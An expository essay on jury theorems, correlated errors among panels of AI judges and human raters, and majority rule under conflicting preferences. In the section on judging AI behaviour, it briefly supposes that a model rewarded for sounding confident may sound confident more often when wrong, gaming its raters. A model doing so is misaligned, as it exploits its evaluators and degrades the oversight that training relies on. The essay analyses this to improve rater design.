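Developers who use AI models as judges sometimes form panels that decide by majority, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

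The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters, from 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39). An unlimited panel with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent voters.

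The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. Hard questions could explain some of this gap, since voters of all kinds tend to fail on them. Kohli tested this by holding fixed the correct label and the amount of disagreement among the human labellers. These two factors accounted for only 7 per cent of the gap, or 13.5 per cent with a finer division of the pairs. Difficulty may explain more than this, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find difficult.

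Some of the shared errors may also be defensible readings that most human labellers did not favour. This explains little of the result, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

Kohli found similar results on two other sets of language questions, with effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48. In a test closer to the work of human raters, the nine models chose between pairs of AI replies. Their effective number was 2.0, and the majority was right 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent for the best model. Asking the models to reason step by step about the original sentence pairs increased the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Giving more accurate models more weight raised the panel's accuracy on those pairs by only 0.2 percentage points.

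Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 28 models that approved or rejected 1,557 items. The items came from four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematical problems, reviewing computer programs, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, giving 174,384 votes.

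Li and Hai assume that a model approves an item when a hidden score passes a cut-off. They estimate the correlation between different models' scores, called the latent correlation. Among openly available models from different families, it averaged 0.58 for items that deserved approval and 0.60 for items that did not. A latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.4 at most, which is close to Kohli's figure.

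If all the models have accuracy p and all pairs have latent correlation r, the error rate of a very large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, this is about 14 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one model. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the same floor for the best possible way of combining the votes, so replacing majority rule with a cleverer rule would not remove it.

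Correlation also affects how many approvals a committee should require when wrongly approving an item is especially harmful. If each of five models approves a bad item with probability 0.2, all five approve it about 0.03 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 20 per cent of the time when their errors are perfectly correlated. In the second case, requiring unanimity is no safer than relying on one model.

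Li and Hai estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the items and used them to choose thresholds for the other half. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Thresholds that accounted for the costs of errors but assumed independence reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for correlation as well reduced it to 50.77. The two cost-based methods chose different thresholds in 41 per cent of cases, but more than four-fifths of the improvement came from accounting for costs. A committee that uses simple majority when one error is much worse than the other should therefore adjust its threshold for costs before it accounts for correlation.

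Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. On average, however, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

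The 15 models averaged about 75 per cent accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98 per cent of the questions. Some of the shared errors had easily identified causes. A few questions referred to a document that none of the models had received, and others depended on court rulings too recent to be in their training data. The researchers also found a faulty question among the ten hardest for the models.

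Choosing models from different companies does not reliably reduce shared errors. In Turkmen and colleagues' tests on medical questions, latent correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. But in Kohli's data, the average error correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. After adjusting for task and capability, Li and Hai found no clear effect of family for items that deserved rejection. Measuring shared errors directly on questions with known answers is safer than inferring independence from company names.

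### Where voting among similar models helped

Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. In their study, the majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and beat the average model by about ten percentage points. Kohli's panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points. Someone who knows which model is best should usually prefer it to these panels, but identifying the best model requires a set of questions with reliable answers. Without such a set, a majority vote is better than picking a model at random.

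Panels of models are typically only slightly more accurate than the best single model. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small language models check answers against a reference solution. The best of all possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge. Turkmen and colleagues did slightly better by choosing models for the new information each one added. Five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3 per cent on the medical questions, against 17.0 per cent when the researchers picked the most accurate models. These panels used an estimate of the best possible rule rather than a simple majority.

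Models can also make different errors because they receive different information. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) built three classifiers on a single model to decide whether speakers at council meetings were officials or members of the public. One classifier used a fixed set of examples, another used examples from people who spoke at around the same time, and the third used the remarks of the speakers immediately before and after. Their majority vote was correct for 87.7 per cent of 1,761 speakers, while the individual classifiers scored 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 per cent. The majority was clearly better than the two weaker classifiers, but its one-point lead over the strongest could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

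Even repeated answers from the same model are sometimes worth combining. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting over repeated attempts raised average accuracy from 48.6 to 53.2 per cent on four sets of mathematical and general-knowledge questions. Li and Hai, by contrast, found almost no gain from asking a model to approve or reject the same item three times, and the median latent correlation between its answers was 1.00.

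The difference between the tasks may explain this. A small model can make mistakes at many points in a long calculation, and different mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers, while correct attempts all agree. With only two options, every wrong vote supports the same wrong answer. Repetition also doesn't help when a model makes the same faulty inference each time. Yang and colleagues therefore had another model compare the arguments where they diverged, instead of counting votes. This improved on majority voting by about three percentage points on average.

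### Human raters

Kohli's data also allow a rough comparison with people. Ten human labels per sentence pair were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. This implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, which is well below that of the AI models but still high enough that no number of raters would be worth more than about 6 to 12 independent ones.

For this estimate, Kohli drew labels at random from all those given to a pair, without tracking who gave which label. The method can reveal that some sentences mislead many people, but not that particular people tend to be misled together, so it cannot show how much correlation comes from similar backgrounds, shared training or use of the same software.

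Instructions are an obvious common cause, because a developer usually gives all its raters the same ones. Suppose the guidelines for judging the savings-account reply define "misleading" as "containing a false statement". The reply falsely says that the account has no fees, so careful raters will reject it. If the assistant had listed the account's benefits and left out the fee, the same raters would approve the reply, even though customers might still believe there was no fee. Hiring ten times as many raters would not correct that error. But shared instructions also remove some errors, since raters would otherwise disagree just because they defined "misleading" differently.

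Similar backgrounds can have the same effect. Raters who all have experience with bank accounts may assume that everyone knows to look for a second-year fee, and so miss that a newcomer would be misled. On questions of value, agreement within such a group may reflect what its members want rather than a shared mistake.

Raters who consult the same AI tool resemble followers of an opinion leader. Suppose that each rater has a competence of 0.6 without the tool and that the tool is right 90 per cent of the time. If each rater adopts its answer on more than one-sixth of the questions, a very large panel is wrong whenever the tool is, and its accuracy levels off at 90 per cent. A panel of three may still gain from the tool, because a majority of three independent raters would be right only 65 per cent of the time. Heavy use of the tool would make a panel of 101 less accurate, because it could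 reach 98 per cent if its members judged independently. Kaniovski and Zaigraev describe a related model by Thomas Mulligan, in which an opinion leader makes voters more competent but also more dependent, and unlimited influence is never best.

A developer can measure how shared instructions or tools affect raters' errors by giving different ones to separate groups and testing all the raters on questions with known answers. If errors are more strongly correlated within groups than between them, the instructions or tools are a likely cause. Combining raters from different groups would then add more independent information than adding raters to a single group.

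## Competence, and its conflict with independence

The 100 people who relied on the bank's incomplete summary make independent mistakes if we hold the summary fixed. But most people who read only that summary will approve the misleading reply, so their competence on this question is below 1/2. Holding the summary fixed can therefore satisfy the jury theorem's independence premise but violate its competence premise.

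### General and specific competence

The competence in the simple theorem is general, an average over all questions of a kind. Specific competence is a voter's probability of being right given the particular facts of one case, such as the evidence available. If x stands for those facts and p(x) for specific competence when they hold, then

general competence = Σ P(x) p(x), summed over every possible x.

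Suppose raters check an assistant's replies about bank charges against the banks' own summaries. A rater is right with probability 0.8 when the summary is complete and 0.2 when it omits a charge. If a quarter of the summaries omit one, a rater's general competence is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. But on any particular reply, the rater's probability of being right is either 0.8 or 0.2.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks its economic advisers at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers may answer most such questions correctly and still get this one wrong. The published figures may make the banks look healthier than they are, or the advisers may all interpret the figures using the same faulty theory.

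General competence also depends on which questions one averages over. Anyone would count as incompetent if the average included only questions they get wrong. The premise of general competence is plausible for a natural class of questions, such as all the criminal cases that come before a court, because misleading evidence is uncommon in them.

### Why the two premises are not justified together

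Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, begins with a defence of the theorem whose two halves are each reasonable but treat the case differently. The argument for competence is that judges are right in most criminal cases, so it considers a case drawn at random from a large class. The argument for independence holds a single case fixed and claims that, given the evidence and discussion in that case, nothing else links one judge's vote to another's.

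In the single case, Dietrich holds fixed the correct verdict and every influence that more than one judge shares. The shared influences include evidence, such as fingerprints or a witness's testimony, and things with no bearing on guilt, such as the temperature of the courtroom or birdsong that puts the judges in an optimistic mood. Only private influences can still vary, such as how well each judge slept or whether one of them missed part of the testimony. Independence is then a safe assumption, as long as the judges don't copy one another's votes.

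Competence is not justified, because the shared influences may point the wrong way. An observer can often see which way they point, but not whether it is the right way. If the evidence strongly suggests guilt, nearly every judge will convict, so competence is close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if the defendant is innocent. To know which case holds, the observer would already have to know the right verdict.

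Holding the case fixed also removes most of the benefit of a large group. If the judges share all their evidence and respond to nothing else, each vote is practically certain in advance, so a hundred judges are hardly better than one.

If the case varies, competence becomes plausible again, but independence fails, because one voter's error again makes it more likely that the evidence is misleading and therefore that other voters are wrong too.

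In a later survey of jury theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann add that votes can be correlated even without misleading evidence. If guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, one juror's correct vote makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and so that other jurors are right too. Holding guilt or innocence fixed removes this source of correlation but leaves the others. The table shows how each choice affects the two premises.

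| What one holds fixed | Independence | Competence above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| Only the correct answer | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct answer and all shared influences | Plausible | Implausible in misleading cases |

Some unusual groups could satisfy both premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes doctors who each run a separate test for a virus and vote on that result alone. If the tests err independently, whether or not the patient has the virus, each added doctor brings new evidence, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. But a quirk of the patient's physiology could spoil every test at once. Political decisions are even further from this ideal, because voters mostly interpret the same limited information and can't each produce new evidence.

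Which version matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing a voting rule for a court has to consider all the cases the court will hear, and so has to give up independence. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular verdict is in much the same position, because they usually don't know whether the evidence in that case was misleading.

### A tendency to competence

Dietrich and Spiekermann's repair holds the shared influences fixed and weakens the competence assumption. Voters may do worse than chance in some cases, provided that they have a tendency to competence, which means that for every ε > 0, specific competence equals 1/2 + ε at least as often as it equals 1/2 − ε. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as one of 0.4, and 0.9 at least as common as 0.1. The theorem also assumes that all voters have the same competence in any given case.

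Under these premises, the probability of a correct majority still grows with the size of the group (apart from a few special cases in which it stays constant). But it approaches

P(specific competence > 1/2) + ½ P(specific competence = 1/2),

which is below 1 unless voters are better than chance in every case. A very large majority is right whenever the facts favour the truth, wrong whenever they mislead, and no better than a coin toss when they do neither.

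The growth follows from the formula for adding two voters to a group of 2m + 1. Adding them changes the majority's accuracy by C(2m+1, m) (p(1 − p))^(m+1) (2p − 1), where p is specific competence. Replacing a competence of 0.6 with 0.4 changes the sign of this expression but not its size. Losses in cases at 0.4 therefore cancel the gains in an equal number of cases at 0.6. Since cases at 0.6 are at least as common, the overall change cannot be negative.

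Suppose that voters have a competence of 0.6 in 80 per cent of cases and 0.4 in the other 20 per cent. Their general competence is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. A majority of 101 voters is right with probability 0.979 in the first kind of case and 0.021 in the second, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.979 + 0.2 × 0.021, or about 79 per cent. Using only the general competence and assuming independence would give about 89 per cent.

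| Voters | Accuracy if votes were independent at 0.56 | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.589 |
| 11 | 0.659 | 0.652 |
| 101 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 1,001 | over 0.999 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.80 |

The two columns are almost identical for small groups, so a test on panels of three would not reveal the problem. The correlation between two voters' errors is only about 0.026, which would be very hard to detect. Yet it is enough to keep the group's accuracy from passing 80 per cent, however many voters there are.

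A 60–40 split among 100 voters is equally likely in both kinds of case. The odds that the majority is right are therefore only about 4 to 1, the same as the odds that the case was not misleading.

High general competence cannot replace the requirement that competence lean upwards. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half of all problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with a competence of 0.49. General competence, the probability that a single voter is right, is therefore 0.74. A majority of 101 is right only about 71 per cent of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 63 per cent, and the figure approaches 50 per cent as the group grows. This is because small groups often get the misleading problems right by luck, but the chance of doing so falls towards zero with group size.

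Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem changes what a reformer should try to improve. In the simple theorem, adding enough voters makes up for almost any lack of skill. In the 80–20 example, a group of 1,001 would gain almost nothing from more members, or from raising competence in the easy cases from 0.6 to 0.7. But if better education or clearer evidence raised competence to 0.6 in half of the misleading cases, the limit would rise from 80 to 90 per cent.

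Even then, some errors would remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the total evidence in a trial can be inconclusive or support the wrong verdict, so perfect reasoners would sometimes convict an innocent person. Dietrich suggests that theorems implying near-certainty make more sense if "correct" means "justified by all the information that the voters hold between them". By that standard, a jury that acquits a guilty defendant for lack of evidence has decided correctly.

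The new competence premise is still an assumption about voters. It is easier to believe than competence in every case, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a particular electorate satisfies it. The theorem also does not cover groups whose members differ in competence.

### Voters who do worse than chance

Some critics doubt that voters are competent even on average. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that a person can easily be "dumber than a coin flip". People apply more or less systematic views to political questions rather than guessing at each one, and a bad system produces wrong answers consistently. In a society where most people hold racist or sexist beliefs, voters could do worse than chance on every question that involves race or sex.

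Dietrich replies that systematic incompetence is unstable, because anyone who notices that they are wrong more often than right can become competent by reversing all their judgments. This reply works well for a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether it rained. It is a weak reply to Estlund's example, because people with a racist outlook rarely get feedback that they would accept as showing they were wrong. Even a forecaster could miss the problem if the errors were confined to one unusual type of weather, since the overall record would look good.

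*The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) gives arguments for and against the assumption that voters are competent. Surveys find voters badly informed, but people who know little may still find reliable shortcuts to a sensible choice, and it is hard to see how ignorance alone would make them worse than random. Misleading information could, however, if everyone took it from the same source. In a large vote, ignorant voters' guesses tend to cancel out, while misinformed voters push the result in one direction.

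Goodin and Estlund suggest that the size of the majority can help to decide whether voters' competence is above or below one half. If a large, independent electorate splits 70 to 30, someone who tends to think well of their fellow citizens will find a competence of 0.3 hard to believe and will trust the majority. A split of 51 to 49 is much less reassuring, because a competence of 0.49 is nearly as credible as one of 0.51.

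A very large majority can suggest that voters did not judge independently. The US Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military action in Vietnam, almost unanimously. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that senators were nearly infallible on such a question, and conclude that they were probably all relying on President Johnson's false account of events. *When Consensus Acquits* models a panel of judges that someone may have captured. Honest and captured panels are hardest to tell apart when the vote is unanimous, so the best rule can be to acquit on a unanimous vote for guilt and to convict when a few judges dissent. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as having such a rule.

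Estlund argues that democratic decisions can have authority without being highly reliable, much as a jury's verdict binds a jailer who privately disagrees with it. The procedure has to do better than chance, and better than any alternative that people with reasonable but differing views could all accept. This standard is far below the near-certainty of the jury theorem, but meeting it still requires some competence, which Estlund hopes to find in public discussion.

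### Very specific truths

Competence can also fail because of how a question divides up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a panel judging whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if the rise will be exactly 2.3 degrees, the evidence will probably fit 2.2 or 2.4 just as well, so most members will say no. Their competence is then below 1/2 if the proposition is true and very high if it is false.

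The example is a variant of an objection by Estlund, which Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate with a choice between a road bridge and a footbridge. One could redraw the options as "a two-lane road bridge with plants and no street lights" and "any other bridge". The first option is then so specific that voters are unlikely to recognise it as the best even when it is.

Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this threatens only the premise that voters are competent whichever answer is correct, and only when one option is much more specific than the other. General competence can stay high, since very specific propositions are usually false. A tendency to competence can also hold, because it allows competence to fall below 1/2 in some cases.

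That answers the objection to the theorem, but it leaves a practical difficulty. Suppose 5 per cent of replies have a certain defect, and raters say "no defect" with probability 0.95 whether or not it is there. Their competence is 0.95 on sound replies and 0.05 on defective ones, so general competence is about 0.9 and the tendency to competence holds. A large majority is right 95 per cent of the time, but only because it approves every reply, and its votes contain no information about which replies are defective. Anyone who uses a vote to find rare defects should therefore measure competence separately on defective and sound items.

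### Whether deliberation helps

Rawls worried that discussion before a vote could undermine the independence the theorem requires. Jeremy Waldron replied that voters lose their independence when they vote for an option because someone else does, not when a good argument changes their minds.

Dietrich and Spiekermann accept Waldron's distinction but think it defends only conditional independence, since an argument that several people hear is still a shared influence on their votes. If the whole discussion is held fixed along with the rest of the evidence, it no longer threatens independence. The remaining question is how the discussion changes specific competence. If the advisers in 2007 had exchanged evidence, for instance, most of them might have been able to answer a question that misled each of them separately.

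According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, deliberation can be expected to improve judgment more often than not, because it gives each person more sources to draw on. Diverse groups have the most to gain, since their members start with the most to share. But people also share misleading evidence, follow poor opinion leaders and set off cascades in which each speaker defers to earlier speakers.

Discussion can even make individuals more accurate and a large majority less so. In the 80–20 example, discussion might make voters more decisive in every case but also turn some easy cases into misleading ones, so that competence becomes 0.9 in 70 per cent of cases and 0.1 in the other 30 per cent. General competence then rises from 0.56 to 0.66, and a majority of three is right 69 per cent of the time instead of 59. But a majority of 101 is right only 70 per cent of the time, down from 79. Someone who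 tested only the individual participants would wrongly conclude that discussion had made the large group more accurate.

Group size can also affect the discussion. In a very large assembly, few members get to speak, and each may feel less responsible for the result and put in less effort. The jury theorems assume instead that a person judges equally well in a group of 3 and a group of 333. If competence falls as the group grows, some finite size may be best, although it can be larger than the size at which each member judges best.

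Estlund's case for public discussion starts from an imagined forum in which everyone has equal time and power, addresses the common good and can recognise a good argument. Such a forum would tend to reach just decisions, though it could still make mistakes. Real politics cannot closely resemble it, and Estlund warns against imitating only some of its features. If one side threatens force and nobody can stop it, calm argument by the other side may lead to a worse result than a counter-threat would. Estlund thinks the likely decision should match the ideal forum's, and would allow people to depart further from the forum's conditions to achieve this. The benefits of deliberation are therefore hard to test, because one has to know what the ideal forum would have decided.

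### Voting against one's own evidence

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that sincere voting, which the jury theorem assumes, can be irrational even when everyone wants the same outcome. A vote affects the decision only when the others are evenly split, so a voter who cares only about the decision should consider what such a split would reveal.

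Suppose that you are one of 11 jurors deciding by majority, and that your own evidence suggests guilt. Your vote matters only if the others split 5 to 5. If they are voting honestly, six pieces of evidence then suggest guilt and five suggest innocence. This is too close to justify a conviction if wrongful convictions are much worse than wrongful acquittals, so you should vote to acquit. If every juror reasons this way, the jury acquits unanimously even when all 11 have evidence of guilt. (If the two errors were equally bad and guilt and innocence equally likely beforehand, 6 to 5 would be enough, and you could vote honestly.)

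Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to unanimous juries in 1998. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, and that each of 12 jurors has a private piece of evidence that points the right way with probability 0.8. They all want to convict only if guilt is more than 90 per cent likely. A juror whose evidence suggests innocence can change the verdict only if the other 11 vote to convict. If those 11 vote according to their evidence, that evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 4^11, while the juror's own evidence divides them by 4. The odds of guilt are then over a million to one, so the juror should vote to convict.

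Nobody can rely on the other votes if everyone ignores contrary evidence, so the jurors settle somewhere in between. In the stable outcome, jurors with evidence of guilt always vote to convict, and those with evidence of innocence do so with some probability s. The value of s has to make the latter indifferent between the two votes, which requires

(0.2/0.8) × ((0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s))^11 = 9,

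where 9 is the odds of guilt at a probability of 90 per cent. The solution is about 0.58. The jury then convicts an innocent defendant 0.7 per cent of the time and acquits a guilty one 65 per cent of the time. If 7 votes out of 12 were enough to convict, honest voting would be stable, and both figures would be lower, at about 0.4 and 1.9 per cent. Under the unanimity rule, making the jury larger does not remove the errors. Under any rule that requires a fixed smaller fraction of the votes, the errors vanish as the jury grows.

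The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses three replies. One is that ordinary people may be unable or unwilling to reason in this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* provides evidence against this, at least for small groups. Its subjects decided in groups of three or six, by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information suggested innocence, much as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the decisions of whole groups less well.

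Another reply is that a different procedure can make honest voting rational again, as the 7-vote rule does in the example above. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997) keeps unanimity but allows mistrials or communication among the jurors. Coughlan identifies conditions under which honest voting is then stable, and finds that unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule when jurors vote honestly. The case against unanimous juries therefore depends heavily on the assumption that jurors vote without talking to one another.

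The most persuasive reply for large groups is that people also care about voting honestly. If each voter has competence 0.6, the chance that all the others split evenly is about 1 per cent with 101 voters and about 1 in 30 billion with 1,001. At those odds, even a slight dislike of voting for what one believes is false outweighs any strategic advantage. The problem is therefore serious mainly for small panels and for rules, such as unanimity, that give a single voter a veto.

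Dietrich adds that, in the models, every disagreement comes from a difference in private information. But jurors who have heard the same testimony, discussed it and still disagree are interpreting it differently. A juror who has already taken the others' opinions into account learns nothing new by imagining a tie, and has no reason to vote dishonestly.

### Competence in judging AI behaviour

A single accuracy figure for people who rate AI outputs estimates their general competence, so it can hide a class of cases that most of them get wrong. Suppose a developer tests raters on 1,000 pairs of replies, each with one correct and one incorrect reply. In 900 pairs the correct reply is also the better written, and each rater chooses it 90 per cent of the time. In the other 100 the incorrect reply is more polished and confident, and each rater chooses the correct one only 30 per cent of the time.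 Average accuracy is 84 per cent, but a majority of 101 such raters would choose the incorrect reply in nearly all of those 100 pairs.

The mix of cases may also change. Raters' choices help determine which replies a model learns to produce, and a model rewarded for sounding confident may do so more often when it is wrong. If polish and correctness conflicted in 40 per cent of pairs instead of 10, the raters' average accuracy would fall to 66 per cent, and that of a very large panel would fall from 90 to 60 per cent. The raters would be as skilled as before, but an old test score would no longer reflect their accuracy.

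Raters may also lack the expertise a task requires. Someone who cannot follow a long computer program, and has nothing else to go on, will guess, which adds noise but does not favour the wrong answer. They may instead look for tidy formatting or a reassuring explanation. If faulty programs have these features as often as sound ones, the rater does no better than guessing, and raters who rely on the same features will be wrong about the same programs. If faulty programs have them more often, competence falls below 1/2, and adding more such raters makes the majority less likely to be right.

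Questions about a policy's long-run effects are even harder. An example is whether an assistant that always declines to discuss medication doses will leave its users healthier in five years than one that answers with warnings. If everyone agrees on how to measure health, the question has a common correct answer, but nobody can look it up to check the voters' accuracy. Dietrich's argument that people notice and reverse systematic errors has little force here, because the feedback arrives years later or not at all. The available evidence may also fail to settle the question, and then even flawless reasoning would not make the majority reliable.

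When answers can be checked, a developer can estimate specific competence by grouping test questions by what might mislead people, such as a confident tone, flattery or technical difficulty, and measuring accuracy in each group. Where accuracy is below one half, the developer needs better information for the raters or raters with more expertise. In the savings-account example, giving all 100 people the bank's full list of charges would help more than asking another thousand people to read the summary.

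## Majority rule when people want different things

Some people who judge the savings-account reply have made a mistake that the bank's full list of charges can correct. The 40 people who want gentle criticism from their assistant have not made a mistake that a document could correct, and neither have residents who would rather have a swimming pool than a library. These are questions of preference with no common correct answer, so Condorcet's theorem does not apply to them. People still tend to settle them by majority, and some of the arguments for doing so do not depend on anyone being right.

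### May's theorem

One argument is that majority rule is the only fair way to treat the votes. The mathematician Kenneth May gave this idea an exact form. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, only majority rule meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists them:

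1. Universal domain: the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
2. Anonymity: if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
3. Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
4. Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied, and some voters switch to it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

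The proof starts from anonymity, which means the result can depend only on how many people vote for each option. If the votes are equal and everyone switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one voter then moves from B to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and A keeps winning as more voters follow. With an odd number of voters, 2m + 1, suppose that A did not win with m + 1 votes. By neutrality, B would not win with m + 1 votes either, so A would win or tie with only m. One more vote would then make A the winner, which contradicts the assumption that A did not win with m + 1.

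Other rules violate at least one condition. A procedure that gives a result only when voters mostly agree violates universal domain. A town's rule that gives property owners a second vote violates anonymity. If a developer keeps an assistant's default unless 60 per cent of users want to change it, the rule violates neutrality, because the default can win with 41 per cent of the vote. A rule that requires two-thirds of the vote for either option to win violates positive responsiveness, because a tie at 50–50 is still a tie at 51–49.

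Some of these violations are defensible. The encyclopedia gives the presumption of innocence as a reason to favour one option, and users who have built their work around an old default might have a similar, weaker claim. May's theorem shows what a group gives up by departing from majority rule, but does not prove that a group should never depart from it. The theorem applies only to a single question with two options, and to ballots that record which side a voter prefers but not how strongly.

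### The chance of getting one's way

Another argument for majority rule concerns how often people get what they want. It assumes that a committee member expects to vote on many motions, does not yet know what they will be or which side to take, and wants the rule under which the committee is least likely to reject a motion they support or pass one they oppose. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves a result due to the political scientist Douglas Rae, that simple majority serves this purpose better than any other threshold if members vote independently.

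On any single vote, majority rule satisfies the larger side, so no rule can satisfy more people. A voter picked at random is therefore more likely to get their way under majority rule than under any rule that sometimes lets the smaller side win.

Suppose a committee has three members, each independently and equally likely to support or oppose any motion. Under majority rule, a member fails to get their way only when both others disagree, so each member gets their way 75 per cent of the time. If motions need unanimous support, opponents always get their way but supporters do so only a quarter of the time, for an average of 62.5 per cent. If one member decides everything, that member always gets their way and the other two do so half the time, for an average of about 67 per cent.

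The advantage is smaller in large groups of this kind. With 101 members, majority rule gives each member what they want about 54 per cent of the time, compared with an average of just over 50 per cent if one member decides. The advantage is larger when opinion is lopsided. In the vote on bluntness, a randomly chosen user has a 60 per cent chance of getting what they want if the majority's choice wins, and a 40 per cent chance if the minority's does.

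The Rae–Taylor argument assumes that every win is equally valuable, and it is most persuasive to people who do not know which side they will be on. Both points matter once a group knows who its members are and what they stand to lose.

### Mistakes about one's own interests

People who want different things can still be wrong about how to get them. Suppose a city considers charging people to drive into the centre. The charge would leave 60 per cent of residents better off, mainly because their buses would run faster, and 40 per cent worse off. There is then a voter-specific truth for each resident, a fact about which option is best for that resident or by that resident's standards. Similarly, letting an assistant remember past conversations may be best for one user and worst for another, and either may misjudge it.

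Miller (1994), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, restates a jury theorem for this situation that first appeared in 1986. A voter's true interest is what the voter would prefer if fully informed, and competence is the probability of voting for it. Suppose that option A better serves a share m of the voters, and that everyone has competence c. A receives mc of the vote from people it serves, and (1 − m)(1 − c) from people who choose it by mistake. Its expected share is therefore

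mc + (1 − m)(1 − c) = 1/2 + 2(m − 1/2)(c − 1/2).

For m = 0.6 and c = 0.7, A's expected share of the vote is 0.54. Among 100 voters, A loses on average 18 of its 60 natural supporters and gains 12 of the other 40. The larger group loses more votes to error, so A's expected lead shrinks from 20 votes to 8, but A stays ahead. If voters err independently, A wins about 78 per cent of elections with 100 voters and ties another 6 per cent. With 1,000 voters, it wins more than 99 per cent.

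A is still the correct outcome for the group in one sense, since it serves more of the members. But this depends on who belongs to the group. If the suburbs join the vote on the driving charge, the correct outcome may change even though the charge itself stays the same.

The result can fail if the two groups differ in competence. Drivers may know exactly what the charge would cost them, while bus passengers have only a vague idea of the time they would save. If the drivers have a competence of 0.9 and the passengers 0.55, the expected share of votes for the charge is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37. The charge would almost certainly lose in a large city, although most residents would benefit.

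| Competence of the 60 | Competence of the 40 | Expected votes for A out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 54 |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 72 |

Miller gives a general condition. Write c_A for the average competence of the voters whom A serves better, and c_B for that of the others. If c_A is above 1/2, A can expect to win as long as

m / (1 − m) > (c_B − 1/2) / (c_A − 1/2).

In the driving example, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 8. The passengers would need a competence of about 0.77 to outvote drivers with a competence of 0.9. A poorly informed electorate is therefore less of a problem than one in which one side is better informed than the other.

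The last row of the table could arise if AI models vote on people's behalf and predict the preferences of typical users better than those of unusual ones. The majority would still win under majority rule, but its 60 per cent would appear as 72 per cent, so a rule that gives a minority influence in proportion to its size would give it too little.

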